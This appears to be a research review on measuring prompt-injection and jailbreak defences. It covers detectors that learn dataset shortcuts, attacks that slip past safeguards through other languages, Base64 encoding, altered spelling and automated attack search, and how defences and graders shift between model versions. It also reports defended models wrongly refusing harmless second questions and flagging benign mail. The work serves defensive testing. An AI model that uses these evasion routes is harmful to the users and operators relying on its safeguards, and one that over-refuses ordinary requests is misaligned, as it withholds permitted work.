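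### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a classifier can do well on the pool by recognising where a text comes from. Given the published sizes and proportions, a classifier that identified only the source of each text and guessed the more common label in that source would be correct about 90% of the time. It would have no basis for classifying a text from a new source.

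Fomin tested whether the sources are recognisable by training a separate classifier to name the dataset each text came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the same internal activity as the Llama probe, and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many separate features, each ideally standing for one concept.

Datasets with only one label explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five datasets that mix attacks and harmless texts in reasonable proportions, accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points when Fomin left each one out of training.

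Fomin then looked for the individual features responsible. A classifier gives each feature a weight, and a useful feature should keep roughly the same weight whichever dataset is missing from training. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

where wⱼ is its weight in the classifier trained on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it between 0.3 and 0.7 changes the share from 14% to 56%.

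Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that the deleted features cause the gap.

None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap either. The changes below are in average accuracy on the datasets left out:

- Training the classifier against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset raised accuracy by 0.4 points, with erratic effects on single datasets.
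- Removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identify the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points.
- Giving texts from smaller datasets more weight lowered it by 1.0 points in a strong version and 0.5 in a milder one.
- Balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8 points.
- Balancing attacks against harmless texts made almost no difference.
- Deleting the 22 shortcut features for Gemma raised it by 0.7 points.

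The most informative evidence about the cause comes from an attempt to remove the directions that identify a dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of injected emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on the attacks in tool results. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The signals that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that identify an attack, so deleting one damages the other. Fomin did only limited tuning, so better settings may exist.

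The Enron figures suggest that operators could reduce false alarms by adding their own harmless mail to the training data. False alarms were rare when that data included emails from the same source, and most operators can collect and label such mail. The remedy is only partial because operators cannot collect examples of attacks that nobody has sent yet.

### The same detector on different test sets

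Recall also depends heavily on which attacks are tested. ProtectAI's detector caught 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test set of *PIDS-Bench*. Fomin tested version 2 of the detector, which Shire and Kim had also used, on injections hidden in emails, tables, code and tool results. It caught 8.0% of them, with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. Fomin's figure is more relevant to the email assistant, because attacks on it arrive inside other people's text. Deepset's detector caught more than 99.9% of Fomin's attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

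Some products use a general language model as the detector and ask it whether a text is an attack. Fomin tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and four versions of the question. A plain question gave a recall of 11.0% on hidden injections and a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Adding three worked examples raised these to 46.0% and 3.5%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised them to 93.0% and 18.9%, and the model then flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one of the datasets. An operator who compared the versions by recall alone might therefore choose one that makes an email assistant unusable.

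### Models fine-tuned to resist injection

Shortcuts can also arise when developers train the main model to resist injection. Li, Yu and colleagues tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026). StruQ puts the trusted instruction and the data in separate slots in the prompt, and trains the model to favour the instruction. SecAlign also trains the model on examples of the response it should avoid.

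According to AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025), StruQ reduced the highest attack success rate among several kinds of injection to 45%, and SecAlign reduced it to 8%. The injected instruction was absent from the training data, but the tests used only that one instruction, which asked for a fixed phrase.

Li and colleagues gave the models only harmless inputs. In their test of position bias, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, and they counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer from the response. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the refusal rates were:

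| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they appear, because the second question was in the data slot, where both methods train the model not to follow instructions. Ignoring it was arguably correct. In the Mistral prompts, both questions were in the same instruction, so the difference there does suggest that position mattered. Prompts with five questions gave a similar result. The StruQ version of Mistral answered far fewer questions from the second onwards, while the original model kept answering. A user who asked an assistant built on such a model to summarise one email and draft a reply to another might get only the summary.

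Li and colleagues tested for trigger-word bias with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks. They asked the models to judge whether each prompt was an injection, so this test measured classification, not refusal during normal use. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8 prompts before fine-tuning, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. Mistral wrongly flagged 3 before fine-tuning, 17 with StruQ and none with SecAlign. These changes are much smaller than the "up to 50%" that Li and colleagues give in their abstract, where they also attribute the effect to a single word.

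Two external detectors showed the large increases. ProtectAI's detector flagged 53.9% of the trigger-word prompts, compared with 13.8% of a separate set of ordinary prompts, and Lakera Guard flagged 58.5% compared with 9.1%. Because the two sets differ in more than the trigger words, Li and colleagues also removed those words from the 113 prompts and ran them again. ProtectAI's rate fell to 23.8%, so the words accounted for about 30 percentage points. Lakera Guard still flagged 47.7%, so something else in the prompts caused most of its false alarms.

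The evidence for topic bias is the weakest of the three. Li and colleagues compared average accuracy on three sets of exam questions whose subjects differ from those in the defences' training data. StruQ lowered Llama 3's average from 31.6% to 12.8%, the largest drop in the results, although the abstract mentions drops of up to 40%. Li and colleagues did not test the models on familiar topics for comparison, so the loss could be a general side effect of fine-tuning. Three of the four averages for the defended models are also within a tenth of a percentage point of the averages from the prompts with two questions, so the topic result may largely repeat the position result.

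### What a fixed test set can establish

A fixed test set works well for finding shortcuts, because the tester can change one feature, such as a trigger word or the source of the texts, and attribute any difference in the results to it. It also works well for measuring over-blocking. People who send harmless email don't rewrite it to set off a detector, so a false-positive rate measured on a large, recent sample of real mail should hold until the mail changes.

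Recall on a fixed test set does not show how well a detector handles attackers who react to it. Shire and Kim assumed an attacker who draws on a fixed collection of six types of attack and learns nothing from failed attempts. Fomin warns that a small gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing does not mean a detector can withstand someone who adapts to it. A detector with 98% recall still misses one in fifty of the attacks in the test set, and an attacker who finds one of those can use it repeatedly. Measuring how hard such an attack is to find requires adaptive testing, in which the tester revises each attempt after seeing the response.

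Another limitation of leaving out datasets is that it measures only the differences between the datasets in the pool. If they resemble one another more than they resemble a company's mail, the test will overestimate how well the classifier will work on that mail. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets, so a left-out dataset was not always entirely new to the classifier.

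Tests of a detector alone also leave out the main model, so they cannot give an attack success rate. DistilBERT let through 56.5% of the attacks in programming, but Shire and Kim did not check whether any model would have acted on them.

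## Tests that change only the language or the encoding

The prompts in *PIDS-Bench* are all in English, and two collections of attacks usually differ in subject, length and style as well as wording. To find out whether surface form alone changes the result, a tester writes one request in several languages, scripts, spellings or encodings and gives each version to the same system. If every version means the same thing, differences in the results come from the form.

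The tester also needs a harmless request on a similar subject in every form, because a refusal rate alone can mislead:

| Harmful request | Harmless request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answer | The defence works in this form |
| Answer | Answer | The model can read the form, but the defence does not cover it |
| Refusal | Refusal | The defence blocks the form itself |
| Irrelevant reply | Irrelevant reply | The model cannot read the form |

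Most multilingual studies measure how often models refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a crime. An instruction injected into an email may be innocuous in itself, such as to forward a message, so these studies are only indirect evidence about the email assistant. They do show how far safety training carries over to other languages.

### Language, setting and jailbreak wording

A product can mix languages, for example when an English system prompt precedes a Spanish email. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) therefore changed the language of separate parts of each prompt while keeping the same 190 harmful behaviours. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in all nine configurations, a difference of four requests. A Mistral model's refusal rate varied more. The study recommends recording the language of each part and the amount of translated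 text, because a list of the languages in a prompt doesn't include either.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of language and setting separately. It used 670 tasks in four versions, combining English or Korean with American or Korean institutions, and another 565 tasks that varied only the language. Every task had a harmless counterpart. The models generally produced less harmful content in Korean.

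Many of these prompts contained jailbreak wording. When Lee and colleagues removed it and made the requests directly, closed models were only slightly safer in Korean than in English, and open models were less safe in Korean. Part of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreak wording that lost its effect in translation. A tester who only translated elaborate English attacks would have overestimated how well the open models refuse Korean requests.

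### Uneven training

In 2023, Wei and colleagues attributed such gaps to safety training covering fewer forms of text than general training. A model may therefore understand a request in a form in which it has not learned to refuse. Early tests fitted this explanation. Lee and colleagues cite MultiJail, a translated collection of harmful requests, whose developers found that models gave unsafe answers substantially more often in languages with little training text.

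*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) suggests that models can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In languages with less training text, models refused fewer harmful requests but often still answered harmless ones, so poor comprehension cannot explain the whole drop in refusals. The models' internal activity often still distinguished harmful from harmless requests even where refusals were rare. Adding a signal derived from languages with more training text to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B restored refusals, although languages with less text needed a stronger signal.

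The size of the gap now depends heavily on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured attack success on translated prompts for several leading open models. The rates for five of the languages were:

| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 25.8% |
| Amharic | 0.6% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 13.9% |
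| Basque | 0.6% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 18.2% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14.0% | 25.1% |

The weak languages also differ from model to model. Amharic has the lowest rate of the five for Olmo but the second highest for Llama. An operator who finds the weakest language on one model cannot assume it will be the weakest on the next.

Multilingual training does not always close the gap between English and other languages. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), open-weight models that refused reliably in English often failed to refuse clearly in Somali, even with an explicit safety cue in the prompt. Aya-23, trained for many languages but not officially for Somali, had the lowest Somali refusal rate. Tokenization did not predict refusal rates well either. Gemma-2-9B refused most often and split Somali words into the fewest tokens, but Aya-23 split them into the second fewest.

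### A joint test by government institutes

AI safety institutes and other government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that results in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, both in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese and in languages with less training text, such as Kiswahili. Native speakers validated the translations, and their judgements took precedence over a grading model's.

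The test included 251 prompts that attempted prompt injection or jailbreaking, and the models did worst in this category. However, the testers put the system instructions and the attack into one message, so the models had no role marker showing which instruction ranked higher. The result suggests that injection in other languages is a risk, but an assistant with a separate system prompt might do better or worse.

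Most results come from a single run in each language. Both models are older than those in many current products, so the 10–15% figure is better used as an example of a moderate gap than as an estimate for a new model.

### How BabelSafe chose its rules and languages

Translated tests keep the assumptions of the original, including its idea of what is harmful. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 17 laws, drafts, guidelines and policy frameworks on AI. It pairs each language with a country or region that has such documents, giving 13 language settings, including separate ones for French in France and in Canada. Several European settings share the EU AI Act. The selection leaves out many of the languages in which other studies found the largest gaps, such as Somali and Amharic.

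GPT-5 extracted rules from each article of a document in its original language. It then split compound rules, merged duplicates and grouped the rest into categories. The number of rules per language depends on the documents, so Chinese has 157 and Turkish has 10. Legal professionals rated the extraction's faithfulness to the sources 4.4 out of 5 on average.

Language models then wrote test prompts for each rule directly in the target language. Five models labelled the results, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the items on which at least four agreed. The prompts should read more naturally than translations, but the requests now differ between languages. A lower score in Turkish than in Chinese could therefore come from different rules and scenarios as well as from the language.

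Zhao and colleagues also trained a detector, BabelGuard-7B, on data built from the same rules. Its F1 varied little between languages but a great deal between types of text:

| Type of text | Lowest F1 in any language | Highest F1 in any language |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Requests in professional or bureaucratic wording | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Model responses | 0.62 | 0.68 |

In these well-resourced languages, style mattered more than language. Style had a larger effect on other detectors. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 44% of the plain violations and 4% of those in professional wording. Its low recall partly reflects a policy mismatch, because many of the rules concern duties such as human oversight and documentation, and Zhao and colleagues did not give it the rules. They did give the rules to gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, but its recall still fell from 94% to 72% with the same change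 in style.

BabelGuard's own scores are weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar rules. An earlier version, trained on nine-tenths of the rules, caught 56% of the professionally worded violations of the remaining tenth, or 72% when the prompt included the relevant rule.

### A detector trained for Russian

An operator with many users in one neglected language can train a detector for it. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 464,092 texts, 60% Russian and the rest English. Where they could, they paired harmful texts with harmless ones on the same subject. They applied eight kinds of altered spelling to both, which made odd spelling a less reliable sign of harm in the training data.

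They then tested changes of form on the same 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, apart from a few missing rows:

| Change to the request | In training? | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
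| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

The harmless column matters as much as the other. People type in capitals or forget to switch their keyboard from English to Russian without any bad intent, and the detector flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The detector also has no text normalisation step. Adding one could undo some of the spelling changes but not the informal rewriting, which hid more harmful requests than any other change.

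A good score on one version of a spelling change is weak evidence about another version, even when the two differ only slightly. In an earlier build, the training and test data converted a few letters differently for the wrong keyboard layout, and the detector missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in that layout. It missed 12.5% after Oblakov and colleagues aligned the conversions and rebalanced the training data. The builds differed in other ways too, so alignment may not account for the whole improvement. Over six rounds of added data, recall on altered harmful text and false alarms on altered harmless text repeatedly rose or fell together.

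The detector's recall on Russian prompt injections was 99.9%, but at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps its training data. It caught 91% of 156 new Russian attack prompts that the developers had reserved until the model was final. The reserved set also included 71 safe model responses, and the detector flagged 40 of them (56%), compared with 4.3% in a development set.

The English and Russian versions of the injection test are translations of the same 4,417 attacks, so their results can also be compared. Of the 14 other detectors in the main comparison, nine had higher recall in Russian than in English and five had lower recall. Llama Guard 4's recall was 66% in English and 52.9% in Russian, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's was 83% in English and 90.4% in Russian. The test has no harmless controls, so the results don't show whether the nine recognise Russian attacks better or simply flag more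 Russian text.

### Encodings and protection by inability

An encoding replaces text with other characters according to a fixed rule. Base64, for example, represents any data with 64 common characters, and mail software uses it for attachments.

A model that can't decode an encoding can't follow instructions written in it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* (2025), Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues gave 14 models ten harmful requests in Base64. Three older open-weight models could not decode the requests and gave unrelated replies. Of the models that could decode them, some refused and others answered some of the requests.

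An operator who counted only harmful answers would have rated the three older models as safe as the models that refused. Nguyen and colleagues also counted unrelated replies as successful attacks, so their average success rate of 46% for this encoding overstates the harm. Neither method distinguishes refusing a request from failing to understand it.

The difference matters when a more able version replaces the old one. For the email assistant, the attack success rate in a given encoding is roughly

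attack success rate = share of attacks the model can read × share of those it acts on

Suppose version A can read 5% of encoded injections and acts on 40% of those, so its attack success rate is 2%. Version B has better safety training. It can read 95% of the encoded injections and acts on only 10% of those, but its attack success rate is 9.5%, almost five times as high. The operator could have anticipated the increase by asking both versions to summarise harmless text in the same encoding.

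Nguyen and colleagues compared different models instead of successive versions of one model, so their test shows that protection by inability exists but does not measure how often an update removes it. To measure that, a tester would have to run the same encoded attacks and harmless texts on a model before and after an update, and record comprehension separately from refusal.

Encoding can also be a defence. An application can convert untrusted text into Base64 before the model reads it, which makes the text look very different from the operator's instructions. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the most effective ways to reduce injection, but notes that it can make models worse at some ordinary language tasks. Base64 also makes text about a third longer. Zhang and colleagues combined several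 encodings and report one of the lowest attack success rates, with high performance on all the tasks they tried.

This defence needs a model that can read the encoding well enough to do its task but does not follow instructions in the encoded text. A model update could change either. A version that reads Base64 better should summarise encoded emails better, but it might also follow injected instructions more readily, so the operator has to measure both again.

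### An average of 98%

Suppose the email assistant's operator tests a detector on 100 attacks in each of 15 languages. It catches every attack in 14 languages and 70 of the 100 in the last:

| Languages | Attacks | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 languages | 1,400 | 1,400 | 100% |
| One language | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All 15 | 1,500 | 1,470 | 98% |

The average applies to an attacker who picks a language at random. If the attempts are independent, that attacker has about an 18% chance of getting at least one of ten attacks past the detector, while an attacker who uses only the weak language has a 97% chance.

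Poor detection in one language is even harder to notice when the test set has few examples in that language. The test split of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, has 8,350 injections in English, 16 in Arabic, four in Czech and none in Bengali. A detector that caught every English injection and missed every Arabic one would still have a recall of 99.8% over the two languages.

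Separate figures for each language solve this only if each language has enough test cases. If a detector catches 70 of 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 60% to 78%. If it catches 7 of 10, the interval is about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to tell a serious weakness from a minor one. False-positive rates need the same breakdown, because blocking a third of the harmless mail in a rarely used language barely changes the overall rate.

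### Translation and grading errors

A poor translation can distort the results in either direction. It can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so that the model's answer looks like a safety failure, or make an attack incoherent, so that the attack's failure looks like a strong defence. Vij and colleagues warn that literal translation is not enough, and that leaving English names in a translated prompt mixes languages, which makes the test less effective.

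Native Korean speakers translated the prompts for Lee and colleagues. Where the translators had replaced American references, they also translated the prompts back into English to check the meaning. Where the original contained disguised text, they removed the disguise, translated the text and disguised it again. Otherwise, a translated attack could lose its disguise or become unreadable, and the tester would be comparing two changes at once.

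The model that grades the replies may also be less accurate in some languages. Suppose a system refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu, and the grader recognises 98% of the English refusals but only 85% of the Telugu ones. If the grader never mistakes an answer for a refusal, the measured refusal rates will be 88.2% and 76.5%, a difference of almost 12 points caused entirely by the grader.

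Cultural differences can make refusals hard to recognise. Vij and colleagues found that models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat rejection would seem impolite. In several other languages, including Cantonese and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by partly harmful instructions. A grader that checks for a typical English refusal could misjudge both kinds of reply.

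Researchers disagree about whether to translate replies into English before grading. *Minionese* (2026) did so because its grader, WildGuard, is less reliable in other languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) graded the original replies with GPT-4o, after finding this more accurate in preliminary experiments. The two used different graders, so both choices may be right.

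The two studies also treated unclear replies differently. *Minionese* counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack, which can make a model that doesn't understand a language look dangerous. The 2025 study labelled invalid replies separately and reported only the unsafe ones, which can make the same model look safe. Harmless control prompts in each language help to resolve this ambiguity. In *SomaliBench Eval*, these controls showed that poor command of Somali explained some of the unclear replies, but not the whole gap in refusals.

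Human graders disagree too, so a difference of a few points between two languages may reflect the grading more than the defence. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 replies that GPT-4o had graded. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.63 across languages, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the 2025 study, native speakers agreed with one another most in English, at 0.86 on a similar scale, and least in Bengali, at 0.70.

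## Comparisons of successive model versions on the same prompts

Testers measure the effect of an update by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions and comparing the responses. Most published comparisons use harmful requests, exams or grading tasks rather than emails containing injected instructions. They show how much a model's behaviour can change between versions, but not how often a particular defence fails.

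### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In an early comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. They used a low temperature and left the system prompt at its default. GPT-4 changed a great deal in three months:

| GPT-4's behaviour | March | June |
|---|---|---|
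| Gave its answer in the exact format requested | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Avoided apologies and "as an AI model" when told to | 74% | 19% |
| Answered sensitive questions that it should not answer | 21% | 5% |
| Answered the same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
| Answered questions from opinion surveys | 97.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-4 became worse at following simple instructions but better at resisting harmful requests, so neither measure could have been substituted for the other. GPT-3.5 changed less, and differently. In June it answered 8% of the sensitive questions, up from 2%, and 96% of them when they were placed inside the jailbreak prompt, down from 100%.

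The drop to 0.5% makes the change look larger than it was. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, and the June version used the brackets but capitalised the word. Software that expects the exact text would still have failed.

Between model versions, GPT-4's accuracy on three simple text edits changed by at most four points when each was the only instruction. When a prompt combined two of them, removing quotation marks and adding commas, accuracy dropped by 24%. System prompts usually contain several instructions, so an operator who tests each one separately could miss a failure like this.

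### What the arithmetic and coding tests measured

Two other results led to a dispute over whether GPT-4 had lost ability or only changed how it answered. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

Half of the 1,000 numbers in the arithmetic test were prime, but the June version classified nearly all the numbers as composite. The published proportions imply that it correctly classified 99.8% of the composite numbers and 2.4% of the primes. Its overall accuracy could therefore have fallen anywhere between these two figures, depending on the share of primes in the test.

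The prompt also told the model to reason step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a drop of 8.6 points, compared with 32.9 when it was included. Most of the 32.9-point drop therefore came from the June version no longer following the instruction to reason.

In the coding test, the June version put formatting marks around its programs although the prompt asked for code only. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the 50 problems, while the March version's pass rate stayed at 52%. The results are evidence of worse instruction-following, but not of worse programming. The update would still have broken a product that ran the replies directly.

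### Negative flips

Software developers use regression tests to check that an update has not broken anything that used to work. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, applied such tests to language models that detect toxic comments. They tried four prompts on five GPT-3.5 models and two datasets, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons. One update, between two snapshots that OpenAI served under the same alias, lowered the simplest prompt's accuracy by 9.6 points on one dataset and raised the accuracy of a prompt with worked examples by 4.1 points.

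Accuracy rose in the other 33 comparisons, but in 29 of them the new model misclassified at least one text that the old model had classified correctly. A test case that the old version passes and the new version fails is called a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. Over all comparisons, 10.9% of individual predictions were negative flips.

The flips were concentrated in toxic texts, which the detector is meant to catch. In a dataset of discussions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the texts but 90% of the negative flips. Overall accuracy can easily hide such a change when few texts are toxic. In the other dataset, only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any combination of model and prompt that Ma and colleagues tested.

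For the email assistant, suppose the operator has a replay set, a fixed collection of past attacks to run on each new version. A version passes a case if it does not act on the attack. With 1,000 attacks, the results might be:

| | Version B passes | Version B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Version A fails | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 90% to 93%, but 110 of the 1,000 outcomes change. Of these, 40 are negative flips, which are attacks that version A resisted and version B acts on. The number of negative flips can't be worked out from the totals alone, because scores of 900 and 930 are consistent with anything from 0 to 70.

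Those 40 cases could matter more than the three-point gain. If the operator had already blocklisted the 100 attacks that had succeeded against version A, none of the 1,000 attacks would still succeed against version A, but 40 would succeed against version B.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on deploying language models, propose tracking the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions:

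D = probability that gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)

Here x is a request and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as an answer, a refusal or an authorised action. When the only outcomes are pass and fail, D and the rise in the score, Δ, together give the number of negative flips among n cases:

negative flips = n × (D − Δ) / 2 = 1,000 × (0.11 − 0.03) / 2 = 40

A high D is not necessarily bad, as Abbas and colleagues note, because some changes are improvements. D also does not count changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if both versions summarise an email but version B includes a false claim that the attacker planted, the difference does not add to D.

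### Four generations of Gemma

Resistance to attacks does not necessarily improve with each model generation. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models with an automated search. The search started from 400 harmful requests, varied the attack strategy, encoding and category of harm, and kept the highest-scoring attempt for each combination. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the responses. Mitra ran the search three times on each Gemma model, with different random seeds.

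| Model | Attack success rate | Standard deviation over three seeds | Responses other than refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 3.7 points | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | 10.6 points | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 1.3 points | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 4.2 points | 33.9% |

The last column shows the rate of responses other than refusals, which Mitra called the attack success rate in the paper's first version. The corrected version counts a non-refusal only if the grader also labelled it harmful. This cut the rates to between a third and a half of their earlier values but left the order of the models unchanged.

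All three runs on Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits are as extreme as the one observed, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/20 = 0.10. The first version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra traced to a programming error.

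A simpler test, in which Mitra sent the 400 requests without any search, supports the same pattern. The success rates were 5.2% for Gemma 2, 11.3% for Gemma 3 and 4.6% for Gemma 4. The first two rates correspond to about 21 and 45 requests, a larger difference than chance in the choice of requests would usually produce.

The exact rates are less certain than the models' order. When a larger model reviewed 52 of the highest-scoring responses, it agreed with 34 of the small grader's 46 harmful labels, and agreement beyond chance was weak (kappa = 0.15). The cause of Gemma 3's weakness is unknown, since it differed from Gemma 2 in size and training and was also the first Gemma generation in the study to accept images.

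### Old attacks on new versions

Mitra also replayed the attacks found on each generation against the other three. They succeeded 1.4–7.9% of the time, and least often on Gemma 4. The replayed attacks included some that had failed on the original model, so the share of successful attacks that carried over could be higher. For example, 19.0% of the attempts kept from the search on Gemma 2 had succeeded there. Attacks replayed on Gemma 3 succeeded 4.5–6.7% of the time, so up to about a third of Gemma 2's successful attacks may still have worked on Gemma 3.

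Replaying old attacks can make a new version look safer than it is. An operator who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and only replayed the old attacks would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to less than 7%. A new search for attacks on Gemma 3 raised the rate to 33.7%. The old attacks had been selected for their success on Gemma 2, and many were specific to that model.

The weak areas also changed between versions. The success rate for cybercrime requests was 47.2% on Gemma 2, 83.3% on Gemma 3 and 1.9% on Gemma 4. For misinformation it was 16.7%, 79.6% and 52.8%, although the last figure varied widely between seeds. A replay set built mainly from cybercrime attacks would have missed most of the attacks that still worked on Gemma 4.

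A replay set that contains only attacks that worked on version A cannot contain a negative flip, however much worse version B is, because version A failed every case. The operator also needs to keep attacks that version A resisted. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a fixed regression set and a fresh set of inputs that differ from the old ones. The fixed set shows which old cases changed, and the fresh set can reveal new weaknesses.

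### When the grader changes

Like many safety studies, Mitra's uses a language model to grade the responses. Graders are updated too, and a new grader can change the measured attack success rate even if the tested model stays the same.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured this effect for search results. They had 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human assessors' grades. One prompt asked for the grade directly. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a fixed list of questions, and the grade was derived from those ratings.

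Newer versions did not consistently grade better. On one of the two test collections, updating from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under the direct prompt, but increased it from 39.0% to 45.1% under the question-based prompt.

Yu and colleagues report a negative flip rate of 28.0% for this update under the direct prompt. They describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades, which means the update reversed nearly half of the correct ones. The older model was right at most 60% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct grades could lower agreement by no more than 17 points, but agreement fell by 20 to 22.

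Smaller updates caused fewer reversals. The negative flip rate under the direct prompt was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. It was 5.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, even though overall agreement improved.

A grader can also become stricter or more lenient across the board. For Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 models scored 977 Brazilian student essays out of 1,000 points. The average score changed in all five comparisons between versions:

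| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points even though their writing had not changed. Correlation with human scores would not have revealed the drop, because it ignores a constant shift in scores and was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 graders.

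Sunkavalli proposes having both versions of the grader score a fixed group of essays, called an anchor set. An anchor set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift required about 100. The operator has to score the anchor set with the old grader before it becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study and could not use it for the English essays.

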